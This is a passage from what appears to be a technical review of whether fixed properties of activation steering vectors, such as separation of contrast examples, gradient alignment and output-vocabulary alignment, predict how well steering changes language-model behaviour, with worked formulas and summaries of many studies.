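Real vectors can come close to this. Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for each question separately. In all 40 datasets, the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. In one corrigibility dataset, the slopes formed a single cluster around the median. For myopic reward, a preference for quick rewards over larger later ones, they formed two clusters with the median in between, so the median described few of the questions.

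Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. Vectors worked better towards B for corrigibility and towards A for a model's awareness of being a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they tended to work better towards "Yes". These two factors explained a large part of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because such a preference adds the same amount to m at every strength and so does not change the slope. A descriptor that predicts the slope may therefore partly be predicting how well a vector makes the model write "B".

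Rewording the examples doesn't solve the problem either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors from all seven types had the desired effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. ASTEER is somewhat more encouraging for forecasts that give one number per concept, since its results varied less between prompts than between concepts.

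### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect descriptor can't correlate perfectly with a noisy measurement. Let t be a vector's true steerability and e the measurement error, so that the measured value is y = t + e. Assume that the error is unrelated to t and to the descriptor x. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

R = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)]

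One can estimate R by measuring every vector twice. The two sets of results share t but not the errors, so the correlation between the two sets is R.

Because x is unrelated to the error, its covariance with y is the same as its covariance with t. Only the standard deviation (sd) that one divides by is larger:

corr(x, y) = cov(x, t) / [sd(x) × sd(y)] = corr(x, t) × sd(t)/sd(y) = corr(x, t) × √R

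Since corr(x, t) is at most 1, the observed correlation is at most √R.

Suppose that true steerability has a standard deviation of 4 points across vectors and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances are 16 and 9, so R is 16/25, or 0.64, and the ceiling is √0.64, or 0.8. A descriptor with a true correlation of 0.6 would have a measured correlation of 0.48. Averaging four independent measurements of each vector would cut the error variance to 2.25 and raise the ceiling to 0.94. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations. Noise usually lowers rank correlations too, but not by exactly this factor.

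The same algebra limits how well effects on individual prompts can be predicted. Let t be a concept's average effect and e the amount by which a particular prompt differs from that average. If t has variance 4 and e has variance 12, R is 0.25. A descriptor with one value per concept then can't correlate above 0.5 with the effects on individual prompts, even if it predicts the averages perfectly.

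Khan and colleagues argue that, because of measurement error, the true correlations for their descriptors are probably stronger than the reported ones. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and in a check of 160 answers the search found only 57.5 per cent of the refusals. Their conclusion would follow if the misses were random. If the search missed the same share of refusals for every feature, a measured rise of 10 points would correspond to a true rise of about 17, and the ranking of features might hardly change. If it missed a larger share for some kinds of feature than for others, the error could be related to the descriptor, and the observed correlation could be too high or too low. The search got worse at high strengths, agreeing with an independent judge on 60 per cent of answers at strength 10 and 50 per cent at strength 20.

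Their coarse set of strengths affects the rankings less. Almost all of the 88 values of α* from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B are 2, 3 or 5, but a perfect descriptor could still reach a rank correlation of 0.93 with them. So the ties alone can't explain why the correlations there were only about −0.3.

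## Why should a fixed property forecast the effect at all?

A static descriptor is the same for every prompt, while the effect of steering varies with the prompt and the steering strength. There is still reason to expect a connection, because a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance, and the slope of that line is a property of the unsteered model.

### The first-order argument

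Let f be any number that the model computes after the steered layer, such as the logit of a token or the activation of an SAE feature in a later layer. Its gradient, ∇f(h), is a vector as long as h. Each entry gives the rate at which f changes when the matching entry of h changes and the others stay put. Steering changes entry i by αvᵢ, so for a small push the contributions add up to

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α ∇f(h) · v

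The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the gradient is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) and v is (0, 4, −2), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, so a strength of 0.5 should raise f by about 0.8.

The gradient depends on h and therefore on the prompt, but v does not. Over many prompts, the average effect is about α × (average gradient) · v. Both vectors in that product are fixed, so a fixed property can forecast the average effect. If the gradient is similar on every prompt, the same number also forecasts individual effects. If the gradient varies a lot, the average may be close to zero even though v has large effects in both directions, which would look like the anti-steerable examples Tan and colleagues found.

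*First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from fine-tuned weights. The derivative it uses also depends on the activation, so the method substitutes the fixed matrix closest to that derivative over a sample of activations.

### What the descriptors stand in for

The dot product equals the length of the gradient times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. A descriptor can predict the effect if it tracks one of these factors and the other two vary too little to obscure the relationship.

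| Descriptor | What it stands in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between positive and negative examples | Length of v | The gradient |
| Agreement in direction between contrast pairs | How well a single v represents all the pairs | The gradient |
| Projection of v onto the output vocabulary | Direct effect on the token scores | The response of the layers in between |
| Crowding around an SAE feature's decoder direction | How many later features v will disturb | The actual gradients of those features |
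| How often features fire together | The same | Whether one feature influences the other |
| How often and how strongly a feature fires | The usual starting state | The direction of the push |

The rows on crowding and joint firing follow Duan, who applies the first-order formula to side effects. Steering disturbs a later feature if α ∇f · v exceeds a threshold, where f is that feature's activation. A decoder direction with many close neighbours is more likely to overlap with the gradients of many later features. This assumes that those gradients resemble decoder directions at the steered layer. Duan offers the derivation only as motivation for the experiments.

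Some descriptors don't depend on the gradient. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the separation of positive and negative examples and the quality of steering. The first-order formula is consistent with that result, since a long vector has little effect if it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

For SAE features, one can write the whole product out. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) approximates the probability p that a feature fires with an S-shaped function of its input. To first order, steering changes it by

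Δp ≈ αβ × p(1 − p) × (e · v)

Here e is the feature's encoder direction and β is a constant that sets the function's steepness. The term e · v comes from weights alone, while p(1 − p) depends on the starting state. It is 0.25 for a feature that fires half the time and about 0.01 for one that fires 99 per cent of the time, so the same push changes the second feature's probability about 1/25 as much. A descriptor based only on weights does not include this difference in starting state.

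### A toy example

Suppose f is tanh(w · h), where w is a fixed vector. Tanh is steep around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. Let w · v be 0.5, so each unit of strength raises w · h by 0.5.

| Starting value of w · h | Strength | Forecast change in f | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.964 |

The forecast is almost exact for the small push from zero. At strength 4, it is twice the true value and more than f could rise. From a start of 2, f is already near its maximum, so steering has almost no effect. From −2, the forecast is far too low because the push carries h into the steep part of the curve. The effect therefore depends on the strength and the starting state as well as on the vector.

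A forecast that gets the sizes of effects wrong can still rank them correctly. If all the vectors act on the same f from the same starting point, ranking them by w · v also ranks them by effect at any positive strength, because tanh is always increasing. If the starting points differ, even the exact gradient can rank them wrongly. From −2, the vector above raises f at a rate of only 0.035 per unit of strength, while a weaker vector, with w · v = 0.2, raises it at a rate of 0.2 from zero. But at strength 4, the weaker vector raises f by 0.664 and the stronger one raises it by 0.964. Comparisons between concepts probably face this problem of different starting points, since each concept has its own f and its own usual starting point.

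The tanh comes from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which derives this S-shaped curve for the probability of a concept, with constants that depend on the prompt. The prompt stops mattering at enormous strengths because a real transformer rescales the residual stream before computing its token scores, which makes h negligible and leaves only v and the output matrix. One can therefore calculate the response at very low and very high strengths without steering, but useful strengths lie in between.

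### How quickly the approximation breaks down

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the terms the first-order formula neglects grow with the square of the push. For small pushes, doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the error. The size of the error also depends on the curvature of f along v, meaning how fast the slope changes.

Curvature can differ greatly from one direction to another. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the probability of one chosen token at the start of the answer. In each of 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They then removed the 15 most strongly curved directions from difference-of-means vectors. The new vectors had a cosine above 0.97 with the originals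 but steered generated text better in all 25 tests. In one case, a score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Most descriptors of v would hardly distinguish between two vectors that similar.

Azizi and colleagues also argue that the strongly curved directions reverse the intended behaviour, but their evidence for this is weaker. They count steering as a failure whenever the undesired token is more probable than the desired one, even if steering narrowed the gap. The curved directions failed on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs by this measure, but random directions also failed on 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions.

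They computed their curvature estimate with the steering vector already applied at strength 1, so it is not a static descriptor. The directions with the highest curvature had almost nothing in common with those along which ordinary activations vary most. The average cosine between the two sets was 0.077, about what random sets would give. How activations vary on ordinary text, which is a static property, therefore reveals little about where the model is sensitive.

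### Reading a concept and writing it

A direction reads a concept if its dot product with the activation reveals whether the concept is present. It writes the concept if adding it to the activation makes the output express the concept. Unlike reading, writing depends on the gradient.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 in formal text and 0 otherwise. The later layers use only the second. The direction (1, 0) detects formality perfectly, but adding it does nothing, because its dot product with the output's gradient, (0, 1), is zero. The difference of means is (1, 1), and adding it does have an effect. A linear probe can put its weight on either number, since both separate the examples equally well. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found that probes detected concepts as well as difference-of-means vectors did but steered worse.

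Steering with a difference of means can fail too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, such as one to answer in JSON and the other in plain text. A difference-of-means direction separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 for following the system prompt and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one per type of conflict, scored 0.530.

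Still, steering with a direction that reads a concept often moves the output slightly toward that concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this by steering with vectors for 53 concepts on unrelated prompts, then having the unsteered model reread the resulting text. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 48 of the vectors moved the text's activations in the intended direction, compared with 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The shifts were small, averaging 0.35 standard deviations in the larger model at a slightly higher strength. A measure of how well a direction reads a concept may therefore give some information about its steering effect, but it can't replace the gradient. In a related result, Billa found that steering failed to bring out concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output matrix.

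### The Jacobian

If the effect depends on the gradient, one can compute the gradient directly. The Jacobian, J, stacks the gradients of many downstream quantities, so the product Jv contains the first-order effect of v on all of them. The Jacobian is the exact local descriptor, and the other descriptors approximate it.

Forecasting a steering effect can take little computation. The gradient of one quantity on one prompt requires a single backward pass, the calculation used in training, which takes roughly twice as much computation as processing the prompt. The dot product of that gradient with each decoder direction in an SAE then gives a forecast for the entire dictionary. Computing the full matrix of derivatives between two layers takes more work. In Gemma-2-2B, this matrix has 2,304 × 2,304 entries, or 5.3 million, and it is different for every prompt.

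The forecast applies only to quantities that change smoothly, such as the logit difference that Tan and colleagues use. It does not apply to a judge's verdict on a finished answer, because the text switches abruptly from one word to another as the probabilities change.

Forecasts can be excellent for small pushes. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) compressed the Jacobians of GPT-2-large to 32 dimensions and used them to predict how much a push at each layer would move the final activation along a concept's direction. On new prompts, ranking the layers by predicted effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by measured effect, with a ρ of 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset they plotted. For the smallest GPT-2, ρ averaged about 0.77.

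However, the experiment measured pushes with a strength of only 0.1 along a direction of length 1, so it essentially compared an estimated slope with the true slope. It also ranked layers for a given concept, rather than ranking concepts, and did not judge any generated text. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as deliberately local.

A Jacobian from one prompt is useful for another only if the two prompts have similar Jacobians. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between arbitrary prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Even prompts about a single topic scored only around 0.5 there. Panickssery and colleagues found that middle layers are often the best place to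 steer, so fixed descriptors may be least reliable where people most want to use them. The score also compares only the directions in which pushes come out of a layer, so two Jacobians could match on it and still map the same v to different outputs.

Skifstad and colleagues used Jacobians to build a controller that measures how strongly a concept is present at each layer and adjusts the steering strength accordingly. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced toxic continuations from 5.14 to 0.12 per cent. Recomputing the Jacobians for every new token would have been too slow, so the controller uses Jacobians computed in advance. But it still responds to the current activation, so its success is not evidence that a fixed number would be enough to forecast the effect of steering.

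*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a matrix that reproduces the model's output exactly for one input by holding the nonlinear parts at the values they take on that input. A matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" could steer a sentence about a painting towards the bridge. But steering changes the values that this method holds fixed, so the matrix doesn't give the model's exact response.

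### How far effective steering goes

The first-order argument requires small pushes, but effective pushes can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the changes that occur naturally when a model performs a task. They tested a Qwen model on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and came in two versions, one with correct answers and one with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

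The natural change is the difference between the activations on the two versions. The steering vectors, built from the outputs of selected attention heads, were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The table shows how much each intervention on the shuffled prompts improved the correct answer's score. A value of 1 means the intervention improved the score as much as copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

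| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Copying the natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The tiny effects at natural size are compatible with the first-order formula. If the effect were exactly proportional to strength, making the Qwen vector 77 times shorter would reduce 0.544 to 0.007, which is the measured value. For Llama the same calculation gives 0.032, about twice the measured value. Two strengths per model are too few to show that the effect is linear, but a slope measured at zero strength might have predicted the effect fairly well in Qwen and roughly in Llama.

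The results are a bigger problem for descriptors that measure how natural activations differ between tasks. Copying the real activation into the chosen layer had almost no effect, so the difference between the two activations there could not produce the behaviour by itself. In Qwen, the effect was not very specific to the direction either. Three other directions, including a vector for a different task, scored between 0.612 and 0.665 at the same length, while a random one scored 0.175. A descriptor of how well a vector matches its task would have ranked these directions wrongly. In Llama, none of the alternatives scored above 0.085.

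Natural-sized changes can work in other settings. Shih and colleagues trained another Qwen model to keep a written record of a changing state, then edited the activation at the latest entry using the average difference between two states. The model applied the next step to the edited state in 80 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits. Difference-of-means steering at strength 1 is also roughly natural in size, and it made Llama 2 13B Chat clearly more corrigible. The figures of 77 and 26 come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so they are not typical of steering in general.

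### Straight lines through curved regions

The effect of steering depends on direction as well as distance. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. A straight line between two days crosses the inside of the loop, where activations do not normally occur.

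When the activation was moved from one day to another along the curved route, probability passed through the days in between, whereas on the straight route it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The straight route also pushed the model's output probabilities further from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.93 on the straight route and 0.34 on the curved one. The straight route was also worse for months, letters and ages, and the ratio of straight to curved deviation averaged 2.8 across the four tasks.

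In QSAR terms, the straight route leaves the applicability domain of any descriptor measured on ordinary activations. But the same study gives a reason to keep such descriptors, because ordinary activations did contain the relevant information. The distance between two answers along the curve, measured without steering, correlated almost perfectly with the difference between the model's output probabilities for them (r = 0.999 for ages), while the straight-line distance correlated at only 0.36.

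The known order in these tasks made it possible to fit a curve. Nobody has an equivalent order for refusal or sycophancy. The experiment also replaced the activation with points between two natural averages, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector regardless of the activation.

A descriptor can predict the effect of steering even at strengths where the first-order formula fails. A regression like Duan's learns from features already steered at the strength in use, so its descriptors only need to vary with the measured effect. Duan steered every feature at strength 1, so a ranking learned from those results may not hold at strength 20.

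## Does clean separation of the training examples predict success?

On multiple-choice questions, steering works better when the training examples with the behaviour are cleanly separated from those without it. The reason is less clear, and there is less evidence for free text. Building a steering vector from contrast pairs already produces a set of activations for each group, so measuring how far apart the two sets lie takes almost no extra computation. If they barely overlap, the model presumably distinguishes the behaviour from its opposite, and the vector between their centres should steer well.

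### Five ways to measure separation

Let Δᵢ be the activation difference for contrast pair i, so that the steering vector v is the average of the Δᵢ. One descriptor is how well these differences agree in direction:

agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Braun mostly uses a closely related measure, the average of cos(Δᵢ, v). If all the differences have the same length, this is about the square root of the pairwise average, so a pairwise average of 0.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5 with v.

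The discriminability index, d′, ignores the pairing. It projects every activation onto the line through the centres of the two clouds, which gives one number per example, and compares the gap between the two averages with the spread around them:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½ × (variance⁺ + variance⁻))

Suppose the positive examples average 3 and the negative ones average 1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2/1, or 2. If the standard deviation is 4, d′ is 2/4, or 0.5. With bell-shaped distributions and a cut-off at 2, about 16 per cent of examples fall on the wrong side in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

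Prajjwal Bhattarai and Tuka Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance⁺ + total variance⁻)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in an activation, so SNR depends on spread in every direction, whereas d′ depends only on spread along v. If an activation were a single number, the example with a standard deviation of 1 would have an SNR of 4/2, or 2. Adding nine more numbers with the same variance, but with means that do not differ between the groups, would lower the SNR to 4/20, or 0.2, and leave d′ at 2.

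Bhattarai and Alhanai also test two descriptors of the clouds' overall shape. The first is manifold capacity, defined as 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate random projections of the two clouds with high probability. Capacity is 0.1 for clouds that need 20 dimensions and 0.02 for clouds that need 100.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the differences Δᵢ vary in. It is roughly 1 / (average of ln r), where r is the distance from each Δᵢ to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour. An average of 0.1 therefore means about ten dimensions.

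### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun and colleagues tested agreement and d′ on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, with Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13, added it at strength 1, and measured the effect on 500 other questions. Steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of the test examples the wrong way, depending on which of seven prompt types they used to build the vectors. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

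Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. The two groups of activations did not overlap along v for the most steerable behaviours, but overlapped heavily for the least steerable ones.

The result for average effects is partly due to the length of v, the average of the differences. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, so v is short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The differences themselves had similar lengths across datasets, so at strength 1 the least steerable behaviours received a push about half as long, which a higher strength could make up for. The share of examples that move the wrong way is better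 evidence, because lengthening a small push changes the size of its effect but usually not the sign.

The measured separation also depends on the direction used. When Braun repeated the analysis along the directions learned by two trained classifiers, even the least steerable behaviours separated with little or no overlap. This is unsurprising, since a flat boundary can split 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions almost however they are labelled. For one classifier, d′ along its direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along v. A user should therefore measure separation along the steering vector itself.

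### Thirty-eight datasets and six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They built vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, using Tan and colleagues' slope. Each combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation.

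The table shows how the descriptors correlated with steerability. Pearson correlations use the values themselves, while Spearman correlations use their ranks. The last two columns pool all six models.

| Descriptor | Pearson, by model | Spearman, by model | Dataset controlled (Pearson / Spearman) | Layer controlled (Pearson / Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
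| Agreement with v | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.07 / −0.05 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai control for the dataset by subtracting each dataset's average from both the descriptor and the steerability. The remaining correlation shows whether a behaviour steers better than its own average at the layers where it separates better than its own average, which helps in choosing a layer. Controlling for the layer compares behaviours at the same layer, which helps in predicting which behaviours will respond to steering. Separation predicts steerability better across behaviours (rank correlation 0.72) than across layers (0.56).

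Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It had the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but agreement with v had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The gaps are small, so a user could reasonably choose either measure.

Intrinsic dimension is a poor predictor of steerability. Its Pearson correlation with steerability was positive in every model for the truthfulness and safety datasets and negative in every model for the personality datasets. A predictor fitted to the truthfulness datasets would therefore tend to rank the personality behaviours in reverse order. The correlation also almost vanished after controlling for layer, so intrinsic dimension probably reflects the depth of the layer at which it is measured.

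The length of v also matters, because steerability is a slope per unit of α and |v|² is the numerator of the SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated this numerator alone with steerability on the personality datasets. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in the smaller Qwen model the numerator correlated more strongly than the full ratio (0.67 against 0.58). Much of the SNR's predictive power in those models may therefore come from longer vectors having larger effects. In the two Llama models, the numerator's correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio's were 0.70 and 0.65, so length can't be the whole explanation.

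The null result from *What Can We Actually Steer?* counts against these findings. Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai checked whether free text stays fluent when a model is steered with well-separated vectors.

### Choosing a layer

Comparing layers may be the weaker use of separation, but it saves the most work because users normally have to search for a layer again with every new behaviour. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) already uses a simple version of this idea, intervening at a layer only if the steering vector, used as a classifier, sorts its own training examples with an F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

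In the 2026 workshop paper *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues ranked the layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT by d′ and found that this reliably identified the best layer for five behaviours. Their expanded version, *Sweep Less, Steer More*, adds a Llama model, a Qwen model and free text. A full search took 110 steered runs per behaviour (22 layers at five strengths). Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5, and trying the three highest takes 15.

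The next table shows what share of the full search's improvement these shortcuts achieved, as a median over 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

| Test | Activations used for the vector | Highest d′ | Best of three highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
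| Free text | Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

This is encouraging, especially for free text, where the vectors came from full answers and a judge model scored the results. The study also tuned steering strength separately at each layer, so a longer vector had less of an advantage than in the studies of slopes.

The medians don't show some failures. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama gave the intended answer 36 per cent of the time without steering, 48 per cent when steered at the layer with the highest d′, and 80 per cent when steered at the best layer. With vectors taken from the last token of the answer, steering at the layer with the highest d′ sometimes produced no improvement.

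A more serious gap is that the study compares d′ only with the full search, not with a fixed or random choice of layers. Middle layers are often the best, so always trying the same three middle layers might work nearly as well. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 97 per cent is due to d′. The geometry was also less useful for judging individual free-text answers, where it gave inconsistent results.

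### Which activations go into the vector

The last row of the table shows that the choice of activations affects both the vector and the descriptor. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by keeping the steering method fixed and changing only the text and token positions from which they took activations. Their 20 targets included mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and searched for the best layers and strength for each source of activations. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

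| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source succeeded more than twice as often as either version of the answer-only source, even though it contained no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that useful activations come from just before the model does something. For example, the model is about to write emojis at the end of a prompt that asks for them, but has already written them by the end of an emoji-filled answer.

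They tested this explanation on 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the antonym of a word, where the model's computation is largely complete once the answer appears. Vectors from the position just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. They also removed the component of the answer-based vectors that lay along the direction found before the answer. In Gemma, this cut the success rate of vectors averaged over prompt and answer from 0.521 to 0.305.

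This explanation led Ye and colleagues to a better way to compute the steering vector. They took the activation on a prompt that left the model about to produce the target, then subtracted the activation on the same final question and half-finished answer without the earlier instruction and examples. This removes what the model would represent at that point anyway. In Gemma, averaging these differences gave a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples.

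Ye and colleagues did not report separation, but their results suggest a limit to how well it predicts success. An answer full of emojis is easy to tell from one without any, so activations from finished answers could well have a high d′ and still make poor steering vectors. In QSAR terms, vectors from different sources belong to different series, so a d′ of 5 from the end of the prompt may not mean the same thing as a d′ of 5 from the end of the answer.

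### Comparing models instead of behaviours

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports the highest correlations, up to 0.97, but it addresses a different question. It ranks models by how readily they respond to steering. These are sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, usually for search or classification, and do not write text.

Raju's main descriptor, task-aligned stability, compares the distances between sentences with their labels:

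stability = ρ(distances between embeddings, distances between labels)

The distance between two labels is 0 if they match and larger if they differ, so the score is high when sentences with the same label lie close together. An unsupervised version splits the numbers in each embedding into two random halves, computes the distances between all the sentences using each half, and correlates the two sets of distances. The final score is the average over 30 splits.

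| Task | Models | Task-aligned | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, positive or negative | 69 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 35 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 35 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The unsupervised correlations were not statistically significant on the two tasks with natural sentences. An embedding can be consistent as a whole without being organised around the distinction someone wants to steer, so a descriptor computed without reference to the target behaviour is unlikely to predict how well steering towards it will work.

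The task-aligned correlations are less impressive than they look because of how Raju measured the effect of steering. Raju trained a linear probe to classify the sentences, shifted the embeddings along the probe's weight vector, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. Such a shift adds the same amount to the probe's score for every sentence, which is equivalent to moving the probe's threshold. With two equally common classes, a large enough shift puts every sentence in one class, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A probe that starts at 95 per cent can therefore lose 45 points, compared with only 20 for one that starts at 70 per cent. Models that separate the classes well have more accuracy to lose, and this accounts for part of the correlation.

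An older measure of class separation, the Fisher discriminant, did almost as well, with correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95. Raju found that task-aligned stability still had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and another measure of separation, but these controls do not include the probe's starting accuracy. On the sentence-implication task, the chosen direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as random directions did. These results are weak evidence about which steering vectors will change what a language model writes.

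### A cause, or the sign of a good estimate?

The main objection to explaining steering success by separation is that separation may reflect the quality of the vector and not anything about the behaviour. Suppose the model has a good direction for humour, but the training examples vary widely in topic and style. The average difference would then be a poor estimate of that direction. Separation would be low and steering would fail, but better examples could fix both.

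Bhattarai and Alhanai lean towards this view because of an experiment with artificial activations. They chose a true direction and gave positive examples slightly more of it than negative ones. They then added between 20 and 120 background features, drawn at random from a large dictionary, to every example. They computed v from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the true direction. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and this cosine was 0.91. When they fixed the dictionary and the number of background features, the median correlation was 0.92. The ratio was weakly correlated with the number of background features (−0.33) and uncorrelated with how much the features overlapped (−0.01).

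Some algebra shows why the correlation is so high. The background features follow the same distribution in both groups, so with unlimited examples they would cancel and v would point exactly along the true direction. With n pairs, the squared length of the leftover noise is about the total variance of the two groups divided by n. The squared length of v is the SNR times the same total variance, so noise makes up a share of about 1 / (n × SNR), and

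cosine with true direction ≈ √(1 − 1/(n × SNR))

For 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 gives a cosine of 0.71 and an SNR of 0.05 gives 0.97. This confirms that the SNR measures how accurately a direction has been estimated when the only errors are random. The experiment involves no language model or steering, so it can't show that random errors are why real vectors fail.

Braun's results suggest that too few training examples usually aren't the reason steering fails. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs. But the main experiments used 250 pairs, so more examples of the same kind would hardly have changed the vectors. More examples also can't remove a consistent error, such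 as a tone that always accompanies the behaviour, and they can't help if the behaviour has no single direction.

Braun favours the last explanation because of the results from the seven prompt types. Some put an instruction or five worked examples before the question, and some included the answer letter. The resulting vectors often differed greatly, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 for the same behaviour. Yet the datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were mostly easy with the others, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. If poor training prompts were the problem, another prompt type should have made the difficult behaviours easier to steer, but none did so consistently. Ye and colleagues found large differences between sources, but they measured free text and searched for the best layers and strength each time, whereas Braun measured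 answer letters at one layer.

The same experiment also comes closest to testing whether higher agreement causes better steering. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts raised agreement but did not make steering more reliable. For the prompts without an answer letter, agreement was so high that vectors from only ten pairs were nearly identical to those from all the pairs for most datasets. Agreement probably rose without improving steering because every positive prompt for a behaviour began with the same instruction, so the differences had that text in common. However, Braun tested all the vectors on plain questions, which may have favoured the vectors built from them.

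Neither study claims to have found a cause. Bhattarai and Alhanai write that an unknown third variable could produce both good estimates and good steering. Braun suspects that separation and steerability both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Proving this would require shaping a model's representations during training and then steering the model, which Braun considers infeasible for now.

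Agreement among the training examples is good enough for ranking behaviours as long as the vectors are all made the same way. But it is only a symptom of successful steering, so it is a poor target for optimisation. Rewriting the training prompts to raise agreement may produce a more consistent vector that steers no better, as Braun found.

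## Does alignment with the output vocabulary predict success?

Alignment with the output vocabulary often predicts success for concepts with one-word answers. Separation describes how the model represents its input, but not how later layers turn that representation into text. Billa instead measures how well the right answer can be decoded from an intermediate layer using the model's own output matrix. However, vectors that set the model's task can work without this alignment, and there is little evidence about personas and style.

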